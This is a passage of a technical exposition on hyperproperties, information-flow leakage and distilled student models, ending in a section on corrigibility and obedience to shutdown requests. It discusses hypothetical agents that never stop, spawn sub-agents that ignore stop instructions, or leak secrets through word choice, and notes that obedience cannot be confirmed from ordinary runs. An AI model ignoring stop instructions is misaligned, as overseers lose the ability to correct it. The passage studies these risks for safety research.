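*Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. The trajectory property {t₁, t₂, t₃} accepts any system that produces only those trajectories. The hyperproperty {{t₁}, {t₂, t₃}} accepts only two systems. A system that can produce only t₂ fails, because it must also be able to produce t₃. A hyperproperty can therefore require that something be possible, which no trajectory property can do. Every trajectory property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P.

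Noninterference is not a trajectory property. An agent that always writes "three" reveals nothing about the record, and neither does an agent that always writes "3". If a set P contained exactly the acceptable trajectories, it would have to include all four combinations of record and wording, because each is produced by one of these two agents. But then an agent that writes "three" for staying and "3" for leaving would also satisfy P, even though its wording reveals the record.

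The same argument applies to the requirement that the mean response time over all runs be at most one second. A system with one run of 0.2 seconds and one of 1.6 seconds has a mean of 0.9 seconds, so P would have to contain the slow run. A system with only the slow run would then satisfy P, although its mean is 1.6 seconds. By contrast, a limit on the mean within each run is an ordinary trajectory property.

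Clarkson and Schneider average over the set of response times without weighting them by probability. If the firm weights them and requests time out after a fixed period, the mean is the expected value of a capped quantity, like the day's losses in the previous section, and a close copy nearly preserves it. The guarantee for close copies therefore covers some requirements that no single trajectory can violate.

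Hyperproperties also arise outside security. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) mentions robustness in engineering, which requires that a small disturbance not push a system far from its expected course. Another example is the requirement that a code for noisy channels assign any two different inputs code words that differ in at least d places.

### Two ways to define keeping a secret

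Goguen and Meseguer's original 1982 definition of noninterference applies to deterministic machines. A machine satisfies it if deleting every command from users with access to secrets would not change what other users observe. An agent that chooses its words at random needs a different definition, and researchers have proposed many. Two of them give very different results when a student copies a teacher.

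*Observational determinism* requires a system to look deterministic to anyone without access to the secrets. In a form that suits the office agent,

for all t, t′ in T: if t and t′ have the same public inputs, then t and t′ have the same public outputs.

If two runs of the agent receive the same requests from customers, customers must see the same messages in both, even if the confidential record or the outcomes of random choices differ.

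*Generalized noninterference* allows random variation as long as the secrets don't explain it:

for all t₁, t₂ in T, there is a t₃ in T with the secret inputs of t₁ and the public inputs and outputs of t₂.

In other words, every secret the system might hold remains possible whatever an outsider sees. If t₁ is a run in which the employee is leaving, and t₂ is a run in which the employee is staying and the agent writes "three", then the definition requires a run in which the employee is leaving and the agent writes "three". The leaking agent has no such run. An agent that tosses a coin to choose the wording has runs with all four combinations of secret and wording, so it satisfies generalized noninterference but not observational determinism.

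Conference peer review is a less artificial example. Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, extended Alloy, a language for describing software designs, to check hyperproperties automatically. In their model, a reviewer may know the reviews and decisions for the papers assigned to them, and everything about the other papers is secret. An editor who always follows the most favourable recommendation satisfies both observational determinism and generalized noninterference. An editor who picks arbitrarily among a paper's recommendations violates observational determinism, because a paper with one "accept" and one "major revision" can receive either decision. Generalized noninterference still holds because the choice does not depend on other papers, but it fails if the editor picks from the recommendations for all papers, because a decision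 can then reveal secret information about another paper.

Neither definition suits every purpose. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, describe a program that counts a secret number down to zero. It satisfies observational determinism, but anyone who times it can estimate the number. Some programs also have to reveal part of a secret. A password checker, for example, must tell the user whether the password was right, so the definition needs an exception. Clarkson and colleagues propose comparing only pairs of runs in which the password was right in both or wrong in both.

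### What a tester can learn from finitely many runs

A tester who can watch an agent and restart it at any time can observe only a finite set M of finite runs in finite time. These runs show that some behaviour is possible but cannot rule out other behaviour. Clarkson and Schneider generalise safety and liveness by replacing the single finite run in the original definitions with such a set.

- S is *hypersafety* if every system outside S can produce some finite set M of finite runs such that every system able to produce M also lies outside S.
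- S is *k-safety* if, in addition, M never needs more than k runs.
- L is *hyperliveness* if, for every finite set M of finite runs, some system able to produce M lies in L.

An ordinary safety property is 1-safety because one run is enough to show a violation. Observational determinism is 2-safety because showing a violation takes two runs, with the same public inputs but different public outputs. The firm's wish that the agent check invoices equally often with and without supervision also compares two runs. They prove a violation if they differ only in whether the monitoring page is open and how often the agent checks. However, the tester must be able to produce the unsupervised run.

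Larger values of k arise when the firm tolerates a limited leak. Clarkson and colleagues explain that, for a deterministic program and a uniformly random secret, one standard measure of leakage is at most n bits exactly when no 2ⁿ + 1 runs share the same public inputs and all have different public outputs. A limit of one bit is therefore 3-safety, since three such runs prove that the program exceeds it.

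Secret sharing gives an example of hypersafety with no fixed k. Suppose the firm splits a master password into five shares, all needed to reconstruct it. The agent must never reveal all five, even over many runs. If it reveals one share per run, a tester needs five runs to prove a violation, so this requirement is 5-safety. Suppose instead that the firm may split its secrets into any number of shares and wants the same protection for every secret. Every violation shows up in finitely many runs, but proving one for a secret with a thousand shares may take a thousand runs. The combined requirement is therefore hypersafety but not k-safety for any k.

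The limit on mean response time is hyperliveness because the system might have enough quick runs to bring the mean below one second, however slow the observed runs are. Generalized noninterference is also hyperliveness, because a missing combination of secret and message could always turn up in a later run. Clarkson and Schneider proved the same for a family of policies that require every public observation to be consistent with many possible secrets. Suppose a tester has seen the agent write "three" 10,000 times for employees who are staying and never in 10,000 runs for employees who are leaving. This is strong statistical evidence of a leak, but it doesn't prove that the agent can't write "three" for an employee who is leaving.

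Every hyperproperty, like every trajectory property, is the intersection of a safety part and a liveness part. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a medical system that must keep patient records confidential and must eventually notify patients when someone opens their records. If confidentiality means observational determinism, the first requirement is hypersafety and the second is hyperliveness. Engineers can check k-safety by running k copies of a system side by side, but no comparable general method exists for hyperliveness.

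### Staying within the teacher's support

Programmers often start from a specification that permits several behaviours and remove some of them at each step until a computer can run the result. This process, called *refinement*, replaces T with a subset T′. If T ⊆ P, then T′ ⊆ P, so refinement preserves every trajectory property. A student with finite reverse KL divergence from its teacher is a refinement of that teacher over a fixed number of steps, because it can only do things the teacher could also do.

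Refinement can destroy secrecy, however. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit h, without showing which of the three it chose. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the value of h, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about h. One refinement of this system always outputs h.

To see how much the two systems differ, suppose the secret is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the original system picks each of its three options with probability 1/3. Its output then matches the secret two thirds of the time.

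| Secret | Output | Probability in the original | Probability in the refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The reverse KL divergence, from the refinement to the original, is log [(1/2) / (1/3)] = log 1.5, or about 0.41 nats. The forward divergence is infinite, because the original sometimes outputs the wrong bit and the refinement never does. An observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about the secret. The original already leaks about 0.08 bits on average, even though every output is possible with every secret, and the refinement leaks the full bit.

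The divergence can be much smaller if, as in the previous section's example, the employee is leaving in only one run in 1,000. Suppose each run contains 20 messages that mention a time. In each message, the teacher writes "three" or "3" with equal probability. The student does the same when the employee is staying, but always writes "3" when the employee is leaving. The teacher could produce anything the student writes. The total variation distance is just under 0.001, and the reverse KL divergence is 0.001 × 20 × log 2, or about 0.014 nats. But a colleague who knows this pattern and sees "3" twenty times in a row can be about 99.9% sure that the employee is leaving, because when the employee is staying, the student writes that sequence in only about one run in a million.

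Observational determinism rules this out, because if the teacher's messages depend only on public inputs, a student that stays within the teacher's support has no choice of wording in which to encode the record. The same reasoning applies to every hypersafety requirement. If the student violates one, a finite set of its runs is enough to prove the violation. The teacher can produce those runs too, so it also violates the requirement.

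More generally, a hyperproperty is *subset-closed* if every subset of an acceptable system is also acceptable. Subset-closed hyperproperties are exactly those that every refinement preserves. They include all trajectory properties, all of hypersafety and some requirements that are neither, such as a version of noninterference that also forbids secrets from affecting whether a program finishes. No finite set of runs can prove that a secret had this effect, because a run that hasn't finished yet might still finish. For any hyperproperty that is not subset-closed, some teacher satisfies it while some student within that teacher's support violates it. For example, the student can fail generalized noninterference by never producing one of the required combinations, or exceed the limit on the mean response time by dropping the quick runs.

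If a trained student network has a finite reverse KL divergence from its teacher at every finite length, every finite run of the student is one the teacher could have produced. This preserves the teacher's safety and hypersafety properties indefinitely, but not its liveness properties. Suppose the teacher replies to a request with probability one half at each step until it has replied, while the student always waits. After n steps the reverse KL divergence is n log 2, which is finite, and the teacher could also have waited that long. But the student never replies, while the teacher eventually does with probability 1.

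Second, a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so its support contains every possible text. Any student therefore stays within its teacher's support, and the teacher satisfies no safety property that some text could violate. Such a model also satisfies generalized noninterference, even if 99.9% of its messages contain the confidential record, because every message is possible whatever the record contains. Developers can make the support more informative by cutting off unlikely tokens, but a useful definition of secrecy for these models must account for probabilities.

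If the forward KL divergence is finite, the student can also produce every trajectory the teacher can. If the forward and reverse divergences are both finite over a fixed number of steps, the student and teacher have the same possible trajectories and therefore satisfy the same hyperproperties. The student may still assign different probabilities to those trajectories, which can change how much an observer can infer.

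### Whether stopping is still possible

The firm may also want the agent never to get into a position from which it can't stop. Stopping need not ever happen, so this is different from the liveness property that the agent eventually stops. Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, defines such a requirement, "always possibly P", as follows:

for every t in T and every finite beginning m of t, some t′ in T begins with m and reaches P later.

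One trajectory is not enough to judge whether an agent meets the requirement that it can stop at any point. If an agent works all day without stopping, its trajectory doesn't show whether it could have stopped. Lamport notes that formulas of linear-time logic, which describe one trajectory at a time, cannot express this requirement in general. An engineer can write a formula that works for a particular system, but only by including a description of that system in the formula.

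Lamport doubts that possibility properties reveal much about real systems. If a letter appears on the screen only after someone presses its key, and always appears after that, it seems pointless to also prove that it might appear. Lamport thinks such proofs are mainly useful for checking that a mathematical model makes sense. *Proving What's Possible* (2026), an article in the Computer Things newsletter by a consultant in formal verification, gives an example. A proof that a program always leaves its "Retry" state is useless if the model can never enter that state. But some possibility properties matter in themselves, and the consultant's favourite example is that an owner can shut down their computer, which fails when the settings program keeps interrupting.

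A student can lose such a property while staying extremely close to its teacher. Suppose the teacher stops on its own with probability one in 100,000 at each of 100 steps, and the student is identical except that it never does. The student preserves every safety property of the teacher, since it has only removed trajectories, but it can no longer stop on its own at any point. The total variation distance and the reverse KL divergence are both only about 0.001 despite this loss, while the forward KL divergence is infinite.

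Two agents can have identical distributions over trajectories and still differ in what they can do partway through a run. For example, one agent might toss a coin in the morning, keep the result in a private note, and finish work at noon if the coin came up heads. Another might toss its coin at noon and finish then if it comes up heads. If trajectories record only messages and file operations, both agents produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities. But once the first agent has tossed tails, it can't finish at noon, while the second agent still might. Clarkson and Schneider handle such cases by including more information in each state, such as the private note, so that the trajectories differ. A student trained only on the visible actions doesn't get that information.

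Branching-time logics describe what could happen next from a given state, so they can express that stopping always remains possible. But the best-known ones can't express observational determinism. Clarkson and colleagues explain that a formula in the logic CTL* can refer to "all futures" twice, but the second reference replaces the first, so the formula never compares two futures. Their logic HyperCTL* names each trajectory and keeps all of them available for comparison.

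### Which translations preserve which properties

Compilers raise the same question as distillation. A compiler translates a program from a source language into a target language that a machine can run, and the programmer wants the translation to keep the original's good properties. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) starts from the simplest definition of a correct compiler, under which the compiled program can produce only trajectories that the original could produce. This inclusion is equivalent to preserving every trajectory property. It is sufficient because a trajectory property that holds for all of the original's trajectories also holds for any subset of them. It is necessary because the original's own set of trajectories is a trajectory property that the original satisfies, so the compiled program must satisfy it too.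 Inclusion also preserves every subset-closed hyperproperty.

Compiled programs often run alongside code that nobody has checked, such as a library that may be malicious. In their 2018 paper, Abate and colleagues ask which properties still hold whatever that code does. If the original program has a property no matter what source-language code it runs with, the compiled program should have it no matter what target-language code it runs with. For each class of properties, they found an equivalent condition on attacks. Some source-language code must be able to bring about with the original program whatever an attacker's target-language code can bring about with the compiled one. The class determines how much a single piece of source-language code must reproduce.

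| Class of properties to preserve | What one piece of source-language code must reproduce |
|---|---|
| Safety | Any one finite run |
| All trajectory properties | Any one complete trajectory |
| k-safety | Any k finite runs together |
| Hypersafety | Any finite number of finite runs together |
| Subset-closed hyperproperties | Every trajectory of the compiled program |
| All hyperproperties | Every trajectory of the compiled program and no others |

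Abate and colleagues prove that several of these steps make a difference. To separate safety from all trajectory properties, they use a source language in which every program has a budget of events and stops when the budget runs out. The compiler removes the budget. Any finite run of the compiled program is also possible in the source language with a large enough budget, so the compiler preserves safety properties. But the compiled program can run forever and the original can't, so the compiler doesn't preserve the liveness property that the program eventually stops. The student that waits forever differs from its teacher in the same way.

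Abate and colleagues show that a compiler can preserve trajectory properties without preserving secrecy. Their example compiler makes a program's private variables readable, so an attacker's code can read a secret number and print it. For any single run, some source-language code could have printed the same number by a lucky guess, so no trajectory property reveals the leak. Comparing two runs with different secrets does reveal it, because the same source-language code can't guess correctly in both. They also prove that, for every k, a compiler can preserve k-safety and fail to preserve (k + 1)-safety, so a guarantee about pairs of runs doesn't generally extend to groups of three.

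Hyperliveness has no separate row in the table because preserving it requires preserving all hyperproperties. Suppose a compiled program's set of trajectories, B, differs from the original's. The requirement "the set of possible trajectories is not exactly B" is hyperliveness, because any finite set of runs is consistent with some system whose set of trajectories isn't B. The original program satisfies this requirement, but the compiled one doesn't. A compiler that preserves all hyperliveness therefore can't replace a scheduler that picks tasks in an arbitrary order with one that uses a fixed order.

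Some requirements compare different programs, for example that one program always runs faster than another. Preserving these *relational* hyperproperties is harder still, because attackers must learn nothing about a program's code or its data. Abate and colleagues showed that a simple translation between two small languages can achieve this. A trained student has no such proof, and the hierarchy ignores probabilities. But the hierarchy still indicates how much of the teacher's behaviour a student would have to reproduce to preserve each kind of property when users are hostile.

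All of this assumes that trajectories record the same things before and after translation. The 2019 paper also covers cases where they don't, such as a compiled program that can run out of memory although its source language has no such event. Each property of the original then survives only in a weaker form that also permits the program to stop early at any point. "The program never writes to the network after reading a file" still holds, but "every request eventually gets a reply" may not. Noninterference also weakens if an observer of the compiled program can see more than the original trajectories record, such as how long each step takes. A firm that compares only the text of student and teacher faces the same problem. The student could match the teacher word for word and still reveal the secret by taking slightly longer to answer when the record lists the employee as leaving.

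## Keeping secrets when behaviour is random

Researchers call the firm's requirement that the confidential record not change the probability of any message *probabilistic noninterference*:

P(o | s, x) = P(o | s′, x) for all outputs o, public inputs x and secrets s and s′.

*HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) uses a classic program to show what this adds to definitions based on possible trajectories. The program runs two tasks side by side, and a scheduler tosses a fair coin to decide which takes the next step. One task writes 1 to a public variable in a single step. The other counts a secret number h down to zero and then writes 2 to the same variable. The final value is 1 only if the counting task finishes before the other takes its step. This has probability 1/4 if h is 0, because the counting task then needs two steps, and 1/4,096 if h is 5, because it then needs twelve. Both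 final values are possible whatever h is, so the program counts as secure under a definition that considers only what is possible. But if h is equally likely to be 0 or 5, an observer who sees a 1 can be 99.9% sure that h is 0.

### Stating the requirement in logic

Engineers who verify random systems often use the logic PCTL, which can express requirements such as "from this state, the probability of ever reaching a failure is at most 0.01". PCTL follows one run at a time, so it can't require two starting states to give the same probability. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's logic, HyperPCTL, gives each starting state a name and allows formulas to compare them. For the two-task program, the requirement becomes:

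for all starting states σ and σ′, P(final value 1 from σ) = P(final value 1 from σ′), and likewise for 2.

To check a formula that refers to two states, the algorithm builds a model of two copies of the system running together, so a system with 1,000 states produces a model with a million pairs of states. For a fixed formula, the running time grows polynomially with the size of the system, but each additional state the formula refers to multiplies the size of the model by the number of states in the system.

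Later logics extend this approach. HyperPCTL*, from *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019), can refer to random runs as well as states, and its formulas can be tested by sampling. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) covers systems in which some choices have no known probability, such as what a customer will ask next. No algorithm can decide every formula of its logic, but the paper gives methods for proving or refuting many of the useful ones.

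HyperPCTL protects only secrets that the system holds at the start. Suppose the personnel department replaces the confidential record at noon, and the new entry doesn't depend on the old one. An agent that ignores the morning's record but lets the afternoon's record determine its wording produces the same distribution of messages whatever the record said at nine o'clock. It therefore passes, although its afternoon messages reveal the new entry. Carelli and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, return to James Gray's original definition from the early 1990s, which rules this out. Let H be the secret inputs so far, L the public inputs and O the visible outputs. At every step,

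P(next output | H, L, O) = P(next output | L, O) whenever P(H, L, O) > 0.

Under Gray's requirement, someone who already knows the public history could not predict the next message any better by also learning the secret history. Carelli and Finkbeiner's logic can express this requirement because its formulas can condition on the past. Again, no algorithm can check arbitrary formulas of the logic, but Gray's requirement belongs to a fragment that can be checked in polynomial time, given a finite model of the system. The requirement also exempts histories of probability zero, so an agent that would reveal a medical record satisfies it as long as the firm never keeps any.

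### Why being a hyperproperty is not the obstacle

For random systems, the distinction between trajectory properties and hyperproperties can mislead. The requirement that an agent delete a file without permission in at most 1% of runs is a hyperproperty, because no single trajectory can violate it and it applies to the system as a whole. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a similar requirement, that a system finish renewing the shares of a secret within a given time with high probability, and classify it as hyperliveness. But a close copy of a system that meets either requirement will nearly meet it too.

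Whether a student that copies a teacher still meets a requirement the teacher meets depends on continuity. A quantity is continuous in some measure of distance if small changes in the distribution, by that measure, change the quantity only slightly. The probability of an event is continuous in total variation distance. Noninterference is an exact equality, so a student can be arbitrarily close to a teacher that satisfies it and still violate it. How much such a student can leak depends on how the leak is measured and on which of the student's distributions are close to the teacher's.

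### Leakage on average

The most common measure comes from information theory. The entropy H(S) of a secret S is an observer's uncertainty about it in bits, and H(S | O) is the average uncertainty that remains after the observer sees the output O. The difference between them is the *mutual information*:

I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O).

*Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2012) compares two programs that handle a password with four equally likely values. Both violate plain noninterference, but a program that prints the password leaks all 2 bits, while a login program that reports only whether a particular guess is right leaks about 0.81 bits.

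Mutual information is continuous in total variation if the secret and the output have finitely many possible values. Let δ be the distance between the teacher's and student's joint distributions of secret and output, and let h(δ) be the entropy of an event with probability δ. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) writes mutual information as H(S) + H(O) − H(S, O) and bounds the change in each term, which gives a total of at most

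δ log(|O| − 1) + δ log(|S| − 1) + δ log(|O||S| − 1) + 3h(δ),

where |S| and |O| are the numbers of possible secrets and outputs. This works well for small sets but badly for text. A message of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 8,300 bits' worth of possibilities. With δ = 0.001, the formula then allows a change of more than 16 bits, even if the secret is a single bit.

A better bound is available because the student and teacher face the same environment. The secret has the same distribution for both, so H(S) is the same and only H(S | O) can change. Alhejji and Smith (2019), in *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation*, proved that this conditional entropy changes by at most

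δ log(|S| − 1) + h(δ), for δ up to 1 − 1/|S|,

however many outputs there are. For a secret with two values and δ = 0.001, the limit is h(0.001), or about 0.0114 bits.

The number of possible secrets still matters. *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling* (2012) notes that total variation distance alone gives no information about a difference in entropies when the number of values is unlimited. The effect also appears when the number is finite but large. Suppose a student prints a random 128-bit key in one run out of 1,000 and otherwise copies a teacher that never prints it. The distance is 0.001 and the average leak is 0.128 bits, but anyone who sees that one run learns the whole key.

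### A secret that is rarely unusual

In a simpler, earlier example, the employee is leaving in one run in 1,000. The student writes "3" instead of the teacher's "three" only in those runs, so the two joint distributions are 0.001 apart.

| Record | Output | Probability under the teacher | Probability under the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | "three" | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Leaving | "three" | 0.001 | 0 |
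| Leaving | "3" | 0 | 0.001 |

The teacher leaks nothing, while the student leaks all the information in the record, which is h(0.001), or about 0.0114 bits. This is therefore the most that Alhejji and Smith's bound permits.

The number is small because a colleague could already be 99.9% sure, before seeing any message, that the employee was staying. If the employee is leaving, however, the message removes all doubt. The student's outputs for the two records never coincide, so the distance between its two output distributions is 1, the largest possible value. This is a case of the earlier limit ε/p, which allows any behaviour under a condition whose probability p is as small as the distance ε.

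*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any distribution of the secret could produce, so it doesn't depend on how common each secret is. The teacher's capacity is zero, and the student's is 1 bit, which it reaches if leaving and staying are equally likely. If the firm later plans to dismiss half its staff, the student will leak a full bit in every run without any change to its policy.

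Capacity is still continuous if distance is measured more strictly, as the largest distance between the student's and teacher's output distributions for any one value of the secret. If that distance is at most δ, the joint distributions are within δ however common each value is. Alhejji and Smith's bound then applies to every distribution of the secret, and therefore to the maximum. If leaving and staying were equally common in the runs the firm compared, a joint distance of 0.001 would mean a distance of at most 0.002 for each record, and the capacity could rise by at most about 0.021 bits.

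### Worst cases over guesses and outputs

*Min-entropy leakage* measures how much an output helps an attacker who gets one guess at the secret. It is log₂(V′/V), where V is the probability that the best guess is correct before the attacker sees the output, and V′ is the probability afterwards. For any fixed rule for turning outputs into guesses, a correct guess is an ordinary event, so its probability differs by at most δ between teacher and student. The success rate of the best rule therefore also differs by at most δ, and the leakage changes by at most log₂(1 + δ/V).

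This limit is reassuring only if the secret is already easy to guess. In the example of the rarely unusual record, V is 0.999 and the student leaks only about 0.0014 bits. Suppose instead that the secret is which of 1,000 equally likely employees is leaving, and the student uses "3" for only one of them. The best guess is then twice as likely to be right, so the leakage is 1 bit, although the distance is still 0.001 and the mutual information is still 0.0114 bits. With the 128-bit key, the chance of a correct guess rises from practically zero to one in 1,000, so the min-entropy leakage is about 118 bits, compared with 0.128 bits of mutual information.

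*Differential privacy* is stricter still, because it limits the evidence that any single output can provide. Researchers developed it for databases, where changing one person's entry must not change the probability of any result by more than a fixed factor. Applied to a secret, it requires that for any two values s and s′ and any set A of outputs,

P(A | s) ≤ e^λ × P(A | s′).

When λ = 0, the property is noninterference. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's example is a survey about an embarrassing activity. Each participant tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has engaged in the activity says "yes" with probability 3/4, compared with 1/4 for someone who hasn't. For either answer, the ratio between the two groups' probabilities is at most 3, so λ = ln 3.

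Closeness in total variation doesn't preserve this guarantee, even if it holds for every value of the secret. Suppose a student runs the survey correctly, except that once in a million times it adds an exclamation mark to the answer of someone who has engaged in the activity. The student is within one in a million of the teacher in total variation for every participant. But an exclamation mark proves that the participant has engaged in the activity, so no finite λ works. To preserve differential privacy, the student must be close to the teacher in ratio. If every output's probability under the student is within a factor e^κ of its probability under the teacher, for every secret, then the student satisfies the definition with λ + 2κ. A common relaxation adds a small allowance to the right-hand side of the inequality to permit rare exceptions. Closeness in total variation for every secret preserves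 this relaxed version, with a slightly larger allowance.

The table below compares the measures for a secret with few possible values. Its second column gives the student's leak in the example where the employee is leaving in one run in 1,000.

| Measure | Leak in the example | Preserved if the joint distributions are close? | Preserved if the outputs are close for every secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
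| Mutual information | 0.0114 bits | Yes | Yes |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.0014 bits | Yes, if δ is small compared with V | Yes, if δ is small compared with V |
| Channel capacity | 1 bit | No | Yes |
| Differential privacy | No finite λ | No | No |

### Which leaks a finite test can prove

Yasuoka and Terauchi classified limits on leakage as safety or liveness hyperproperties for deterministic programs whose secrets are all equally likely. For these programs, a one-bit limit on min-entropy leakage is 3-safety, as described earlier, and every upper limit on this leakage is hypersafety.

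An upper limit on mutual information is a hyperliveness property. Suppose a tester has seen a program print four different secrets. If these are the only possible secrets, the program leaks 2 bits. But it might accept a million others and print the same word for all of them, and then the average leak is below 0.0001 bits. As long as the number of possible secrets is unknown, no finite set of runs can rule this out. The exception is a limit of zero, which amounts to noninterference under either measure. Two runs with different outputs are enough to refute it.

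So how easily a violation can be proved is a poor guide to whether copying preserves a limit. A limit on mutual information is hard to refute by testing, but a student close to its teacher in total variation nearly preserves it. A few runs can refute a limit on min-entropy leakage, yet the student that marks one employee in 1,000 breaks a limit of half a bit while at a distance of only 0.001 from its teacher. This is consistent with the earlier result that hypersafety survives refinement, because the student writes "3", which the teacher never does, and so isn't a refinement of the teacher.

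For random systems, Clarkson and Schneider found that probabilistic noninterference is hypersafety if the system has finitely many states. This doesn't necessarily hold with infinitely many states, because the probability of a message is a sum over all the hidden ways of producing it, and a finite set of runs may not determine that sum. They also assume that each trajectory records the probabilities of its own steps. A tester who sees only the agent's messages has to estimate those probabilities from frequencies, so they can never be certain of a violation.

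### Language models that give away what they withhold

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) tests whether language models can keep a secret word from influencing their writing. Holtzman and West gave seven models one of 15 words, such as "violin" or "patience", told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A reader, normally the same model, then saw two stories written with different secrets and chose which one went with a given word. Under noninterference, any reader would be right 50% of the time in the long run.

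Although the secret word never appeared in any story, readers matched word and story correctly in 79% of trials for Llama 4, 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 64% for Grok 4. One model with the secret "violin" described a slender stringed instrument of glowing wood. If the 78% is representative, the distributions of Opus's stories for two different words are on average at least 0.34 apart in total variation, because even a perfect reader couldn't do so well if they were closer. For GPT-5.4 the reader was right only 42% of the time, which is also evidence of influence, because a reader who was just guessing would be wrong less often.

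A stronger instruction, to avoid all themes associated with the word, made most models write conspicuously about something else. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds off in his car. GPT-5.4's reader then chose the right story only 9% of the time, so reversing its answers would have made it right 91% of the time. Short jokes leaked nothing measurable. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words, and a model that writes the same thing whatever the secret is can't reveal it.

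*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage in bits. The researchers told eight models to protect a random number, then gave them unrelated tasks. All eight refused direct requests for the number in 160 attempts. The researchers then trained separate decoders to infer the number from the models' answers to the unrelated tasks. For two-digit numbers, the best decoders recovered every test secret from Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A random two-digit number carries 6.64 bits of uncertainty, and the best decoder for Gemini reduced this to 0.54 bits, so the answers revealed at least about 6.1 bits. These are the best results over 18 kinds of prompt and several decoders, so a typical answer may reveal much less. Two of the eight models never leaked more than chance for numbers with four or more digits.

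Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to the models avoiding the digits they were protecting. Across the eight models, stronger avoidance correlated closely with more leakage. A decoder identified 64% of Opus's digits when the confidentiality instruction was a detailed policy, but only 5%, no better than chance, when it was a single line.

The firm wants the agent never to write the secret number, which is an ordinary safety property, and it also wants noninterference. These requirements conflict if the agent sometimes writes random numbers. Noninterference then requires it to write 47 just as often when 47 is the secret as when it isn't. If the agent is trained never to write the secret, an observer who sees enough of its output can identify the secret as the missing number.

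Continuity also means that small copying errors can't remove such a leak. For 100 equally likely secrets and a total variation distance of 0.001, the student's mutual information differs from the teacher's by at most about 0.018 bits. A student that copied Gemini's answers this closely would still reveal about 6 of the 6.64 bits.

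## Obeying a stop instruction that was never given

Gray's definition of secrecy exempts histories of probability zero, which matters little when the firm has no secret for the agent to reveal. If the requirement to obey a stop instruction had the same exemption, any agent would meet it in a year when nobody sends one, yet the firm still wants the agent to be ready to obey.

Soares, Fallenstein and others described this readiness in a 2015 paper as part of *corrigibility*, the disposition to accept correction or shutdown by the people responsible, without manipulating or obstructing them. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, start from that paper's criteria. A corrigible agent

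1. tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least to report the breakage;
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Repairing a button, like obeying a stop instruction, shows in the firm's records only if the occasion arises.

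### A model of one request

Carey and Everitt reduce the problem to a single request to shut down. Their model has five main variables along a path of causes:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is what the agent does before the human's request, H, where H = 0 means "shut down". D₂ is what the agent decides to do in response. S is whether the agent has shut down, with S = 0 if it has. U is the human's utility, a number for how good the outcome is for them. In a longer run, the same diagram applies at every step, and D₁ is everything the agent has done so far.

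Keeping D₂ separate from S allows for cases where the agent decides to stop but can't. For example, if the office agent has set up a second agent to answer customers, and the second agent ignores stop instructions, then S = 0 only once both have stopped. The separation also allows for a person cutting the power, in which case H determines S whatever the agent decides.

Carey and Everitt define *obedience* as

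P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The expression do(H = 0) means replacing whatever normally determines the human's request with the fixed value 0 and leaving the rest of the model alone. The formula therefore asks what would happen if someone sent the instruction, including in runs where nobody would have sent it. A weaker condition is *obedience on distribution*:

P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0.

Obedience on distribution limits the probability of an ordinary event, in which a stop instruction arrives and the agent carries on. Every obedient agent is also obedient on distribution, but so is an agent that never receives a stop instruction, even if it would ignore one.

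### How rare can requests be?

Suppose a teacher always stops when told, and a student is at a total variation distance of 0.001 from it over one run. The student then ignores a stop instruction in at most 0.001 of its runs. If instructions arrive in a fraction p of the student's runs, it disobeys in at most 0.001/p of those runs.

| Runs with a stop instruction | Highest possible rate of disobedience |
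|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 500 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% |
| None | 100%, even at distance zero |

When no instructions are given, an obedient student and one that would ignore every instruction have identical distributions over trajectories, so neither the probability of any event nor any hyperproperty can distinguish them. In this respect obedience is harder to establish than noninterference, because knowing the full distribution would be enough to determine whether noninterference holds.

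Enough recordings can help when stop instructions are rare but do arrive. Suppose the teacher never acts at random and there are a million candidate policies. Foster and colleagues' limit on behaviour cloning then implies, with 99% confidence, that after n recordings the student's chance of departing from the teacher during a run is at most about 147/n. If instructions arrive in one run in 100, the firm needs about 1.5 million recordings for this limit to guarantee that the student's chance of disobeying an instruction is below 1%. If they arrive in one run in 1,000, it needs about 15 million. In both cases, the recordings contain about 15,000 stop instructions.

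None of this implies that the student will disobey. A language model's training data usually includes a lot of text about people telling machines to stop, and the student may respond sensibly the first time it is told to. But its closeness to the teacher on the firm's ordinary runs isn't evidence of whether it will obey.

### When the agent affects whether anyone asks

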